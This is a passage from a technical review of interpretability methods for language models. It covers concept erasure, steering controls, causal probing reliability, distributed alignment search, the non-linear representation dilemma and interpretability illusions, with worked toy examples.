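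The subject's grammatical number shows the same kind of redundancy. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, blocked attention from the verb's position to the subject in BERT. Blocking it in a single layer had almost no effect on agreement, and blocking it in a range of layers lowered agreement accuracy by about 10 points. But stopping every word from attending to the subject lowered accuracy by up to 40 points. Much of the information must therefore reach the verb's position through other words.

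Lasri and colleagues also give an example of an idle direction. A linear probe trained on nouns and verbs together decoded number almost perfectly, but deleting its directions at the masked verb had little effect on agreement. Deleting directions learned from masked verbs did impair agreement there, in the last layers. BERT therefore used number in a different form from the one the joint probe had found.

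To prevent later layers from recovering a property, one can erase it at every layer. *LEACE* did this for parts of speech in several language models. The loss of LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. But the loss of Pythia-6.9B rose from 0.64 to 3.57, which is worse than the 2.66 from predicting each token from its frequency alone. The loss of part-of-speech information can't fully explain that. The edits probably put the model into states that never occur in normal use, where its later layers behave erratically.

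Repeated deletion makes this more likely because every projection shortens the vector, as *Shielded Representations* (2023) points out. There may also be no normal state to aim for, since English nouns in a sentence are singular or plural, and so no sentence produces the activations of a subject that is neither.

### Steering and its control

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations, $h' = h + \alpha v$. If adding a "plural" direction makes "are" more likely after "The key", the direction can influence the verb. But adding a large enough multiple of almost any direction changes the output in some way, so the experiment needs a control.

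Experimenters usually compare $\alpha v$ with a set of random vectors rescaled to the same length and added at the same layer and positions. They measure how much each vector affects the verb and how much it worsens predictions for ordinary text. Without the rescaling, one vector could have a larger effect just because it was longer.

This control is fairly easy to beat, because in 512 dimensions a random push of length 10 typically changes the projection onto any given direction by only about $10/\sqrt{512}$, or 0.44. A harder control is to shuffle the singular and plural labels, recompute the difference of class means and rescale it. The resulting directions tend to be ones along which the activations vary.

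Steering can also remove a concept, by subtracting the activation's projection onto the steering direction. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that this subtraction is a special case of LEACE for activations with mean zero and equal variance in every direction. For other activations, it may not be the smallest edit that removes the concept.

### Susceptibility and dependence

Steering tests whether pushing activations along a direction changes the network's behaviour, while deletion tests whether its normal behaviour depends on the information that direction carries. A direction can pass one test and fail the other.

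Suppose an activation vector has two entries, $x$ and $y$. In ordinary text, $x$ is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, and $y$ is always 0. The next layer computes $x + y$ and outputs "are" if the sum is positive and "is" if it is negative.

| Subject | Normal sum | After adding 3 to $y$ | After deleting $y$ | After deleting $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | −1 ("is") | 2 ("are") | −1 ("is") | 0 (undecided) |
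| Plural | 1 ("are") | 4 ("are") | 1 ("are") | 0 (undecided) |

The verb is susceptible to $y$, since a push makes it plural every time. But it doesn't depend on $y$, which carries no information about the subject. In a larger space, pushing along $y$ would also have a clearly larger effect than pushing along random directions of the same length, so the steering control wouldn't reveal the problem. Looking at the ordinary values of $y$ would reveal it, which is how Solinsky and Pakhomov caught their misleading feature in Pythia-70m.

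Conversely, when a network compares two positions, steering along a direction can have no effect even though deleting the direction does. Suppose the network chooses a verb based on the difference between the projections at the subject and at a later noun. Adding the same amount at every position leaves that difference unchanged, so steering does nothing. Deleting the direction at every position makes the difference zero, so the network can no longer choose the verb. A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use a direction.

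### Control tasks for interventions

Some methods choose a direction because intervening on it changes the output, so a large effect is partly guaranteed. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) adapted Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to measure this problem. The benchmark has 29 grammatical tasks made of paired sentence beginnings, such as "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators", which should be followed by "is" and "are" respectively.

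For each pair, they ran Pythia on the first sentence but replaced the projection of its activation vector with the projection from the second sentence. This is a simple kind of interchange intervention. They measured the effect as a log odds ratio. If "is" was four times as likely as "are" before the swap, and "are" was four times as likely as "is" afterwards, the effect is $\ln(4 \times 4)$, about 2.8.

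The control task keeps the sentences but replaces the two verbs with arbitrary words, "dog" for one class and "give" for the other. There is no reason to expect Pythia to connect a singular author with "dog". If a method still finds a direction that controls which of these words Pythia produces, the effect comes from the power of the method's search. These are the averages for Pythia-6.9B.

| How the direction was chosen | Effect | Effect minus control |
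|---|---|---|
| Search for the largest effect (distributed alignment search) | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of class means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The search had by far the largest effect, but after subtracting the control it did worse than the probe. This was true of every model with at least 160 million parameters. The search even found effects in a newly initialised model. This is an extreme case of susceptibility without dependence, since Pythia does not normally output "dog" after a singular subject.

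Linear discriminant analysis barely beat random directions, although it is designed to separate the two classes. It uses $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, the direction along which LEACE reads a property. The difference of means, $\delta$, was much more effective, and is the direction along which LEACE subtracts the property. A good direction for reading a property can evidently be a poor one for changing it. The estimate of $\Sigma$ was probably also bad, because Arora and colleagues had only 400 training examples per task.

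The random baseline isn't matched for the length of the change to the vector. A swap moves the vector by the difference between the two sentences' projections, which is tiny along a random direction. The score of 0.01 therefore doesn't show what an equally long change along a random direction would do.

### Measuring what an intervention changed

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested how well the edits work. They edited BERT's representation of subject number on sentences like "the boy with the keys [verb] the door", then used separately trained probes to measure the edit's completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how fully the edit changed the represented number of the subject. Selectivity is how little it changed that of the other noun ("keys"), and is unrelated to the selectivity of a probe. Reliability is the harmonic mean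 of the two, so an edit that does nothing scores zero.

A deletion counts as complete if the probe then gives singular and plural a probability of 0.5 each. If it gives 0.9 and 0.1 instead, each probability is 0.4 from its target. The largest possible difference is 0.5, so completeness is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.2.

| Method (BERT's last layer) | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
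| AlterRep | Moves the vector to the other number, linearly | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Moves it to the other number, using a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Deletes number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Deletes number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP use the same classifiers, so the difference between them comes from AlterRep replacing the grammatical number where INLP deletes it. The nonlinear methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. More complete edits also tended to damage BERT's choice of verb more.

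Replacing a value does seem better than deleting it, partly because "boys" is a real alternative to "boy", while a noun without number is not. But the comparison may underrate deletion. The checking probes were trained only on normal activations, so they might give confident answers about abnormal ones even if no information about number is left. Canby and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves. A probe without information about number might also answer according to how common singular subjects are, and the score would then drop because the answer was not 50–50.

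*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies these measures to CausalGym tasks with Llama-3-8B and Pythia-70M. It reports perfect completeness for its own method, HDMI, which was also more reliable than AlterRep and two gradient-based methods on all but one set of tasks. Perfect completeness means that the checking probe predicts the new number with certainty. The model's later layers may use a different direction for number, as BERT's did at the verb, so the effect on the verb has to be measured separately.

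## Matching a network to an algorithm, and why any match can be found

If changing a direction changes the verb, the network probably uses that direction, but this doesn't explain how the network gets from the sentence to the verb. Researchers can test a fuller explanation by writing it as an algorithm with named variables and assigning each variable to a part of the network. They then make matching changes to the algorithm and the network and compare the outputs. If the outputs agree after every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

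To define this more exactly, let $\tau$ translate states of the network $N$ into values of the variables of the algorithm $A$. For every input $x$ and every allowed intervention $i$ on the network, we need

$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = A_{\tau(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big).$$

Changing the network and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

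The usual change is an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input, replaces one part of its state with the value that part has on a source input, and runs the rest of the network. The researcher then makes the corresponding swap in the algorithm and takes its output as the prediction. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction.

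### A network small enough to check by hand

The earlier algorithm for shapes and faces records whether the two shapes match in $B_1$ and whether the two faces match in $B_2$, then answers "yes" if $B_1 = B_2$. We can write an input as four numbers, each 0 or 1, with the two shapes followed by the two faces.

Geiger and colleagues give a small network that does the same thing with arithmetic. It uses the function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the others alone. The first hidden layer has four units:

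$$H_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad H_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad H_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad H_4 = \text{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3).$$

The difference between the shapes is $S = H_1 + H_2$, and the difference between the faces is $F = H_3 + H_4$. The second hidden layer computes $\text{ReLU}(S - F)$, $\text{ReLU}(F - S)$, $S$ and $F$. The output unit adds these four numbers with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, and applies ReLU again. An output of 0 means "yes" and a positive output means "no".

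$H_1$ and $H_2$ are equal exactly when the shapes are the same, so together they correspond to $B_1$. In the same way, $H_3$ and $H_4$ correspond to $B_2$. To test this, we can run the network on (1, 1, 1, 0) and swap in $H_3$ and $H_4$ from (0, 0, 1, 1).

| Run | $H_1, H_2$ | $H_3, H_4$ | Second hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 ("no") |
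| Source (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 ("yes") |
| Base after the swap | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 ("yes") |

In the algorithm, the base input gives $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$, so the answer is "no". Setting $B_2$ to 1, its value on the source, changes the answer to "yes". The network's output changes in the same way.

This swap is an easy test, because it happens to give the network the same hidden state as the source, and so the same answer. The base (1, 0, 1, 0) is a harder test. Both pairs differ, so the network's answer is "yes". After we swap in $H_3$ and $H_4$ from the same source, the second hidden layer is 1, 0, 1, 0 and the output is 0.01, or "no". The algorithm also predicts "no", although the answers for the base and the source were both "yes". The network and the algorithm agree on all other swaps too, so IIA is 100 per cent.

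A wrong assignment, such as matching $B_2$ with $H_3$ alone, would score lower. On the base (1, 1, 0, 1), $H_3$ is already 0, so copying it from (0, 0, 1, 1) changes nothing and the network still outputs "no", where the algorithm predicts "yes". Over all possible pairs of faces, this assignment gets 11 out of 16 swaps right, or 69 per cent, but copying nothing would already score 50 per cent.

### Distributed alignment search

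In networks that nobody built by hand, a variable rarely has neurons to itself. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that decides whether two inputs are both 1. Its two neurons are roughly

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and it answers "yes" if $h_1 + h_2$ is above 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four inputs.

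Suppose we match the first input with $h_1$. The base (0, 1) gives neuron values of −0.34 and 0.94, and the source (1, 1) gives 0.60 and 1.28. If we copy $h_1$ from the source, the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network outputs "no". But the algorithm would output "yes", because both inputs would now be 1.

But each neuron mixes the two inputs, and a rotation by 20 degrees separates them. The new coordinate $0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2$ equals $x_1$, and the other equals $x_2$. If we copy only the coordinate for $x_1$ and rotate back, the neurons become 0.60 and 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "yes". The algorithm was a good description of the network, and the earlier failure came from looking at single neurons.

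For larger networks, distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation by gradient descent:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many rotated coordinates each variable gets. For example, coordinates 1 to 8 could belong to $B_1$ and 9 to 16 to $B_2$. This partition stays fixed.
2. Draw a base input and a source input, choose a variable to swap, and use the algorithm to work out the answer $y^*$ that should follow.
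3. Rotate the layer's activation vectors for both inputs, copy the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, and rotate back.
4. Run the rest of the network and adjust the rotation to make $y^*$ more probable. The network's own weights don't change.
5. After training, measure IIA on pairs of inputs that the search hasn't used.

If $R$ is the rotation, $P$ keeps the coordinates of the swapped variable, and $Q$ keeps all the others, then the new activation vector is

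$$h' = R^{-1}\big(Q R\,h_{\text{base}} + P R\,h_{\text{source}}\big),$$

and the loss is the average of $-\log p(y^* \mid h')$.

Geiger and colleagues tried this on "hierarchical equality", a version of the shapes-and-faces task in which the objects are random vectors. They trained a network with three hidden layers until it solved the task perfectly, then compared it with three algorithms that also solve it. These are the IIAs for layers of 16 neurons with eight coordinates per variable.

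| What the algorithm stores before answering | Layer 1 (%) | Layer 2 (%) | Layer 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair is the same | 100 | 57 | 50 |
| Whether the left pair is the same | 90 | 56 | 50 |
| A copy of the first object | 52 | 53 | 51 |

These scores are somewhat inflated, because they are for the pairs used in training and come from the best of three runs. But the test still clearly distinguishes between the three algorithms, even though they give the same answers. The scores also differ between layers, which suggests that the network has compared the pairs by layer 1. A search over groups of neurons, without a rotation, reached only 60 per cent for the algorithm that compares both pairs.

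A label can be misleading even when the match is perfect. In another experiment, BERT had to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by one word, such as "taxi" in one and "car" in the other. DAS found a subspace in layer 9 that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with an IIA of 100 per cent. Geiger and colleagues then searched inside this subspace and found a part that matched the identity of a single word, with an IIA of up to 98 per cent. They conclude that the subspace stored the two words and not the relation between them. Copying both words also copies whatever relation holds between them, so the original test could not distinguish the two possibilities. The same check on hierarchical equality found no representation of the individual objects, which makes the label "the left pair is the same" more credible.

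They also ran DAS on networks with random weights, which answered no better than chance. In small networks IIA stayed at chance, but it rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Geiger and colleagues conclude that DAS can't construct entirely new behaviour from random structure. Their result seems to support this only for small networks, since with enough random neurons the search found some way to control the output.

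### Maps that do the algorithm's work

A rotation is one kind of alignment map, an invertible function that re-describes a layer's state. Causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be a rotation, and more complicated maps can do part of the computation themselves.

Geiger and colleagues, who described the hand-built network, give an example of such a map. Their second circuit also solves the shapes-and-faces task, but without a separate step for the faces. Its variable $D_1$ is 1 if the shapes are the same. It computes a second variable, $D_2$, from all four inputs at once. The output copies $D_2$, which is already the final answer.

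We can still make this circuit match the algorithm. Let $B_1$ be $D_1$, and let $B_2$ be 1 if $D_1 = D_2$ and 0 otherwise. This map is invertible, because $D_2$ is 1 exactly when $B_1 = B_2$. On the base (1, 0, 1, 0), the shapes differ and the answer is "yes", so $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 1$, which gives $B_1 = 0$ and $B_2 = 0$. On the source (0, 0, 1, 1), $B_2$ is 1. If we swap this value into the base and translate back, $B_1$ and $B_2$ differ, so $D_2$ becomes 0 and the circuit answers "no", as the algorithm predicts.

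Every other swap works too. But the map back to $D_2$ now performs the algorithm's last step, comparing $B_1$ with $B_2$, and the circuit only copies the result.

### Why every algorithm matches

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this problem is completely general. If one allows every invertible alignment map, then a network that solves a task matches every algorithm that solves the same task and whose variables fit into the network. The proof needs five assumptions:

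1. **Countable inputs.** One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and of digital images.
2. **Distinct states.** In every layer, different inputs produce different states.
3. **Reachable answers.** For every layer and every possible answer, some state of that layer makes the rest of the network give that answer, without a tie.
4. **Enough room.** Each variable can have a neuron to itself, in an order that fits the order of the algorithm's steps, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
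5. **Correct answers.** The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights satisfy the second one, and Nikolaou and colleagues' proof extends this to trained language models. The third can fail if a model's last layer is so narrow that some tokens can never be the most probable one, but earlier work suggests this is rare in practice.

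The proof uses the alignment map as a lookup table. We can read each input to the shapes-and-faces task as a binary number, so that (1, 1, 1, 0) is 14 and (0, 0, 1, 1) is 3. Our example network is a single layer with three neurons.

1. The map turns the state that input $n$ produces into the code $(n, n, n)$. The three coordinates belong to $B_1$, to $B_2$ and to the neuron left over. This works because each state comes from only one input.
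2. To read a variable, we look up the input. If the coordinate for $B_2$ is 14, then $B_2$ has the value that the algorithm gives it on input 14, which is 0.
3. If we swap $B_2$ from input 3 into input 14, the code becomes (14, 3, 14). No input produces this code, so we are still free to decide which state it should map back to.
4. The mixed code contains everything we need to work out the algorithm's answer, which is "yes" here. We therefore map it back to a state from which the network answers "yes".

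At least one such state exists by the third assumption. Networks are continuous, so the uncountably many states close enough to it also lead to "yes". There are only countably many mixed codes, so each can have its own state, which keeps the map invertible. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer, and the leftover neurons preserve the information about earlier variables.

The network contributes very little to this match. It has to keep different inputs distinct and be able to give each answer when put into the right state. The alignment map supplies the rest of the match. The fifth assumption covers only runs without a swap, where the map and its inverse cancel out and the network has to produce the correct answer by itself.

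This is a serious problem for content labels. Suppose a language model always chooses the right verb form. It matches an algorithm that first works out whether the subject is plural, but it also matches one that first works out whether the subject is plural or looks plural, and then makes an exception for words like "news". With unrestricted maps, perfect IIA would therefore be no reason to prefer "plural" as the label. Philosophers have discussed a similar triviality problem for physical systems since Hilary Putnam.

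### Can training find these maps?

The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues point out that the map in their proof is an extreme form of overfitting, and that the proof doesn't imply that a researcher could learn such a map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. They therefore tried to learn such maps.

They compared three kinds of alignment map. The simplest gives each variable a set of neurons, the next is a rotation as in DAS, and the most flexible is a reversible neural network. A layer of a reversible network splits its input into halves $a$ and $b$ and computes

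$$a' = a + f(b), \qquad b' = b + g(a'),$$

where $f$ and $g$ can be any small networks. One can always undo this by subtracting $g(a')$ from $b'$ to get $b$, and then $f(b)$ from $a'$ to get $a$. Adding layers makes the map more powerful.

On the hierarchical equality task, rotations gave much the same pattern as in the original DAS experiments, with IIA falling sharply by layer 3 for the algorithms that compare pairs. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, IIA for these algorithms was nearly perfect in every layer of the network being studied. The conclusion that the comparisons are in the early layers therefore depends on the choice of map.

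The same was true of networks with random weights, which can't do the task. With the most powerful map, IIA for the algorithm that compares both pairs was above 80 per cent in the best of five runs, where chance is about 50 per cent. The scores came from pairs that were not used to train the map. As the network itself was trained, simpler maps gradually reached higher scores too.

The theorem doesn't cover these networks, because they don't solve the task. But the proof requires correct answers only when there is no swap, and IIA measures only the network's answers after a swap. This makes it less surprising that a network can do badly on the task and well on IIA.

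### Indirect objects in Pythia

Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on a task called indirect-object identification, using Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt introduces two friends, Juana and then Kristi, who have found a mango, and ends with "Kristi gave it to". The correct continuation is "Juana".

The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. If the giver is mentioned first, the answer is the second name, and otherwise it is the first. In the example, Kristi is giving, so the answer is "Juana". If we swap in the variable's value from a sentence where the giver is mentioned first, the answer should change to "Kristi". The model only has to choose between the two names, so guessing would again score about 50 per cent.

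Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet with reversible maps at the middle layer, IIA was essentially perfect in randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models still matched the algorithm after full training, but less well than before it. Sutter and colleagues suggest that late in training these models' activation vectors come to lie mostly along a few directions, which makes it harder for the map to extract the information it needs.

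For the largest model, they measured IIA at several points during training. The model started to get the task right after about 3,000 steps. A map with eight layers had nearly perfect IIA throughout, even before the first step, so its score was useless for telling when the model had learned anything. With rotations, IIA instead rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

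A low IIA from a reversible map is also hard to interpret. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the smallest random model, the loss stayed flat between about 4,000 and 6,000 steps before suddenly dropping, so stopping before the drop would have looked like a failure to match. They also tested five other training runs of the 410-million-parameter model. In one of them, the model had learned the task, but they found no match even with a complex map. They think the search probably failed because they had not tuned its settings enough.

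### The algorithm that didn't match

One algorithm for hierarchical equality copies the first object and does everything else in a single step. By the theorem, it should match the trained network as well as the other algorithms do, but its IIA stayed at around 50 per cent with all three kinds of map.

To find out why, Sutter and colleagues measured the reversible map's accuracy on the examples it was trained on. It couldn't get above 55 per cent with the usual 1,280,000 examples, but it got above 99 per cent with only 1,000. So the map could memorise a small set of swaps, but it probably lacked the capacity for the full set.

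The network hadn't lost the information, since no two of 1,280,000 random inputs had the same hidden state. But it had pushed some states very close together. The closest inputs with different answers were about twice as far apart as the closest with the same answer. By layer 3, they were about 270 times as far apart (0.089 against 0.00033). To recover the first object, a map has to magnify differences that the network has almost removed.

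In 2025, Geiger and colleagues wrote that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn the maps guaranteed by the theorem. That is true of this algorithm, but reversible networks learned very good maps for most of the others. The failure does show that a test using flexible maps of limited size can still rule out an algorithm. This seems to happen when the network has nearly discarded the information the algorithm needs, which is a sensible reason to rule it out.

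### Networks with a known algorithm

In the experiments so far, nobody knew which algorithm the trained network really used. Sutter and colleagues therefore also trained networks to use a particular one. The inputs were three pairs of random vectors. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ stand for "the first pair is the same", "the middle pair is the same" and "the last pair is the same". Two formulas then always give the same answer:

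$$(a \text{ and } b) \text{ or } (b \text{ and } c) \;=\; b \text{ and } (a \text{ or } c).$$

An algorithm for the left-hand formula stores "$a$ and $b$" and "$b$ and $c$" before answering. An algorithm for the right-hand formula stores "$b$" and "$a$ or $c$".

The researchers swapped parts of the network's second layer between inputs and trained the network to give the answers that the chosen algorithm predicted. This pushed the network to store that algorithm's variables in known places. They then froze the network and tested it against both algorithms. These are the approximate IIAs from the second layer on.

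| Algorithm the network was trained to use | Map | IIA for that algorithm (%) | IIA for the other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand formula | Rotation | 100 | 75 |
| Left-hand formula | Reversible network | 100 | Nearly 100 |
| Right-hand formula | Rotation | 100 | 65 |
| Right-hand formula | Reversible network | 100 | 100 |

This is probably the clearest evidence against unrestricted maps. The test identified the right algorithm both times with rotations, but barely distinguished the two algorithms with reversible networks, even though one had been built in deliberately. The comparison slightly favors rotations, because training had aligned the variables with sets of neurons, which is the easiest case for a linear map.

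### Testing the map on new names

A map that works by memorising should fail on new inputs. In the main Pythia experiments, the test sentences were new but reused names from the sentences used to train the map. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing the map, they could no longer find a match in the random 410-million-parameter model, even with a complex map. In the fully trained model, the reversible map was still perfect and the rotation still did reasonably well.

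So this test separates a model that has learned the task from one that hasn't, which the ordinary test couldn't do. Anyone who reports a high IIA should probably run it. But it doesn't solve the whole problem, because in the experiment with the two formulas, the reversible maps still worked for the wrong algorithm when tested on freshly drawn random vectors. Sutter and colleagues say they don't know why their maps generalise as well as they do, since the proof gives no reason to expect it.

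### The dilemma

Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another way, such as the positions that one recurrent network encodes in concentric layers, but if they allow any map, they can match the network to any algorithm that solves the task. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma, and they see no principled way to balance accuracy against the complexity of the map. Researchers had the same argument about the complexity of probes and didn't settle it.

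They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps when there is reason to think that the network stores the relevant variables linearly. Linear maps seem a reasonable default for language models. Geiger and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly, though most of the searches used linear methods, which weakens this evidence.

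The Pythia results also seem to favour linear maps, because the IIA of these maps followed the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that the IIA of a linear map was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even a rotation may supply some of the ability it is supposed to detect.

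## False matches found with linear maps

Restricting the search to linear maps rules out the match-anything construction, because a linear map can't act as a lookup table. But a linear map can still combine two directions that are unrelated in the network's own computation. Swapping values along the combined direction may then change the output as if the network used that direction.

### Joining a disconnected direction to a dormant one

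Swapping activations along a direction changes the output only if the two inputs have different values along that direction and later layers respond to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, point out that a direction can get these two properties from two other directions. One is a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but doesn't affect later layers, and the other is a dormant direction, which would affect the output but hardly varies on normal inputs. The direction halfway between them has both properties.

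One example is a small network that copies a number $x$ to its output. Its hidden layer is $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$, and its output is $0h_1 + 2h_2 + 1h_3$. Only $h_3$ carries $x$ to the output, because $h_1$ is disconnected (its output weight is 0) and $h_2$ is dormant (its value is always 0).

Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying $h_3$ from the source gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output of 5. Swapping along the line halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ instead raises the base's projection on that line from 0.71 to the source's 3.54. This adds 2 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$, so the hidden layer becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is again 4 + 1 = 5. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore the same for both directions.

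Makelov and colleagues looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small on the indirect-object task, which uses sentences like "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 record whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in layers 9 and 10 use this to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 is between these two groups and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

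They used Geiger and colleagues' distributed alignment search (DAS) to find one direction for name position in that MLP's hidden activations, and another in the activation vector that layer 8 passes on. The MLP multiplies its 3,072 hidden activations by a matrix to get 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on the output. The MLP direction can therefore be split into a part that the matrix maps to zero and a part that affects the output. The direction in the vector that layer 8 passes on can be split similarly, into a part that three of the later heads don't read and a part that they do.

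Each score is the percentage by which a swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log odds. At 100 per cent the preference is gone on average, and above that it reverses.

| What they swapped | Hidden activations of the MLP (%) | Vector passed on by layer 8 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | −8 | 123.6 |
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| That direction without its ignored part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
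| Only its ignored part | 0 | 13.9 |

The direction in the passed-on vector is well supported. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the later heads' attention is most sensitive. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when a part that can't affect anything is removed, and swapping the whole MLP makes the model slightly more confident in the right name.

Makelov and colleagues also ran the search on an MLP with random weights. They took the change that the swap caused in its output and added it to the output of the real MLP. This reduced the model's preference even more than the original direction had, so the direction depends mainly on the MLP's position, not on what it learned. They expect such directions in almost any MLP between two components that communicate, since the MLP receives the information whether or not it uses it.

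Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. Swapping activations along one direction in an MLP could make the model continue "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome", but the effect disappeared without the ignored part of the direction. They connect this to ROME, which changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP's weights. Other researchers had found that ROME works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by changing activations along a single direction, and this too stopped working without the ignored part. A ROME edit does change the model, as intended, but its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

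### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". Activations vary along many directions, and the next weights will remove some of this variation, so even a faithful direction will usually have a part that is removed. They conclude that relying on such a part is not in itself a sign of a bad explanation.

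The paper's main example is the toy network. Removing the ignored part of $h_3$ changes the direction (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0.4, 0.2). By the paper's calculation, swapping along the new direction raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the direction that obviously controls the output keeps just 20 per cent of its effect and fails the test.

This calculation seems to apply the test incorrectly. It leaves the shortened direction at length 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues swap along the line that direction spans, which requires rescaling it to length 1. With the rescaling, the hidden layer becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 3.2 + 1.8 = 5, so nothing is lost. Wu and colleagues mention the rescaling but say it would make the loss larger.

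The toy network doesn't show that the test works either. It has only one output, so removing the part that doesn't affect the output from any direction that has an effect leaves the same line, (0, 2, 1), and the misleading direction also passes. The test can only be informative in a network with many outputs, such as GPT-2's MLP.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The swap in the MLP made GPT-2 choose the wrong name in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They point out that the log-odds score can be 50 per cent when the probability of the right name has only fallen from 0.505 to 0.5025. That is true, but GPT-2 started with much higher odds, typically about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. Reducing the log-odds by 46.7 per cent leaves about 6.5 to 1, which is a considerable effect for one component at one position.

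Their objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction that turns "Paris" into "Rome" for one pair of sentences matches an algorithm that just returns the source's answer, and such a match is unsurprising.

The right description is also disputed. The toy network's output can be written as $x - x + x$, which makes the choice of which copy of $x$ to credit arbitrary. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the toy network, and show that rotating its hidden layer makes the misleading direction the one that carries $x$. The MLP in a real model could similarly contain two directions that both carry name position and cancel out. They think this is unlikely to happen in every MLP between two communicating components, and I think the random weights support their case much more strongly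 than the ignored part does.

As Wu and colleagues argue, the ignored part of a direction proves little by itself. But if the direction is still found after the layer's weights are replaced, it can't be evidence of what the layer learned.

### Gender that seems to control the verb

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a broader kind of false match, which doesn't need an ignored or dormant direction. They imagine adding one neuron to a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects. The neuron is −1 when the subject is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. It has no outgoing connections, so the model behaves exactly as before.

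Suppose the value along the direction that controls the verb is −0.5 for singular subjects, and the model writes "are" when this value is positive. In (gender, number) coordinates, the state for "The man next to the counter" is (−1, −0.5) and the state for "The woman next to the counter" is (+1, −0.5). Their projections on the 45-degree line between gender and number are −1.06 and 0.35. Giving the man's state the woman's projection adds 1 to both coordinates. The result is (0, +0.5), so the model writes "are".

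The swap makes the network appear to follow an absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take "is" and feminine subjects take "are".

| Base | Source | State after the swap | Model's verb | Algorithm's verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | woman | (0, 0.5) | are | are |
| woman | man | (0, −1.5) | is | is |
| man | another man | (−1, −0.5) | is | is |
| woman | another woman | (1, −0.5) | is | are |

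The match is perfect whenever the genders differ. It fails in the last row because the swap changes nothing and the model still writes correct English.

### Definitions and theorem

Sutter and colleagues define a feature by which inputs give it each value and how each value affects the output. A discriminative direction covers the inputs, with every input that has the property above some threshold along it and every input that lacks the property below minus that threshold. A steering direction covers the effect on the output. Pushing a state far enough one way along it produces one kind of output, and pushing it far enough the other way produces the other kind. An alignment map has found a parasite feature if it uses a discriminative direction to move states along a steering direction that is causally independent of it in the network.

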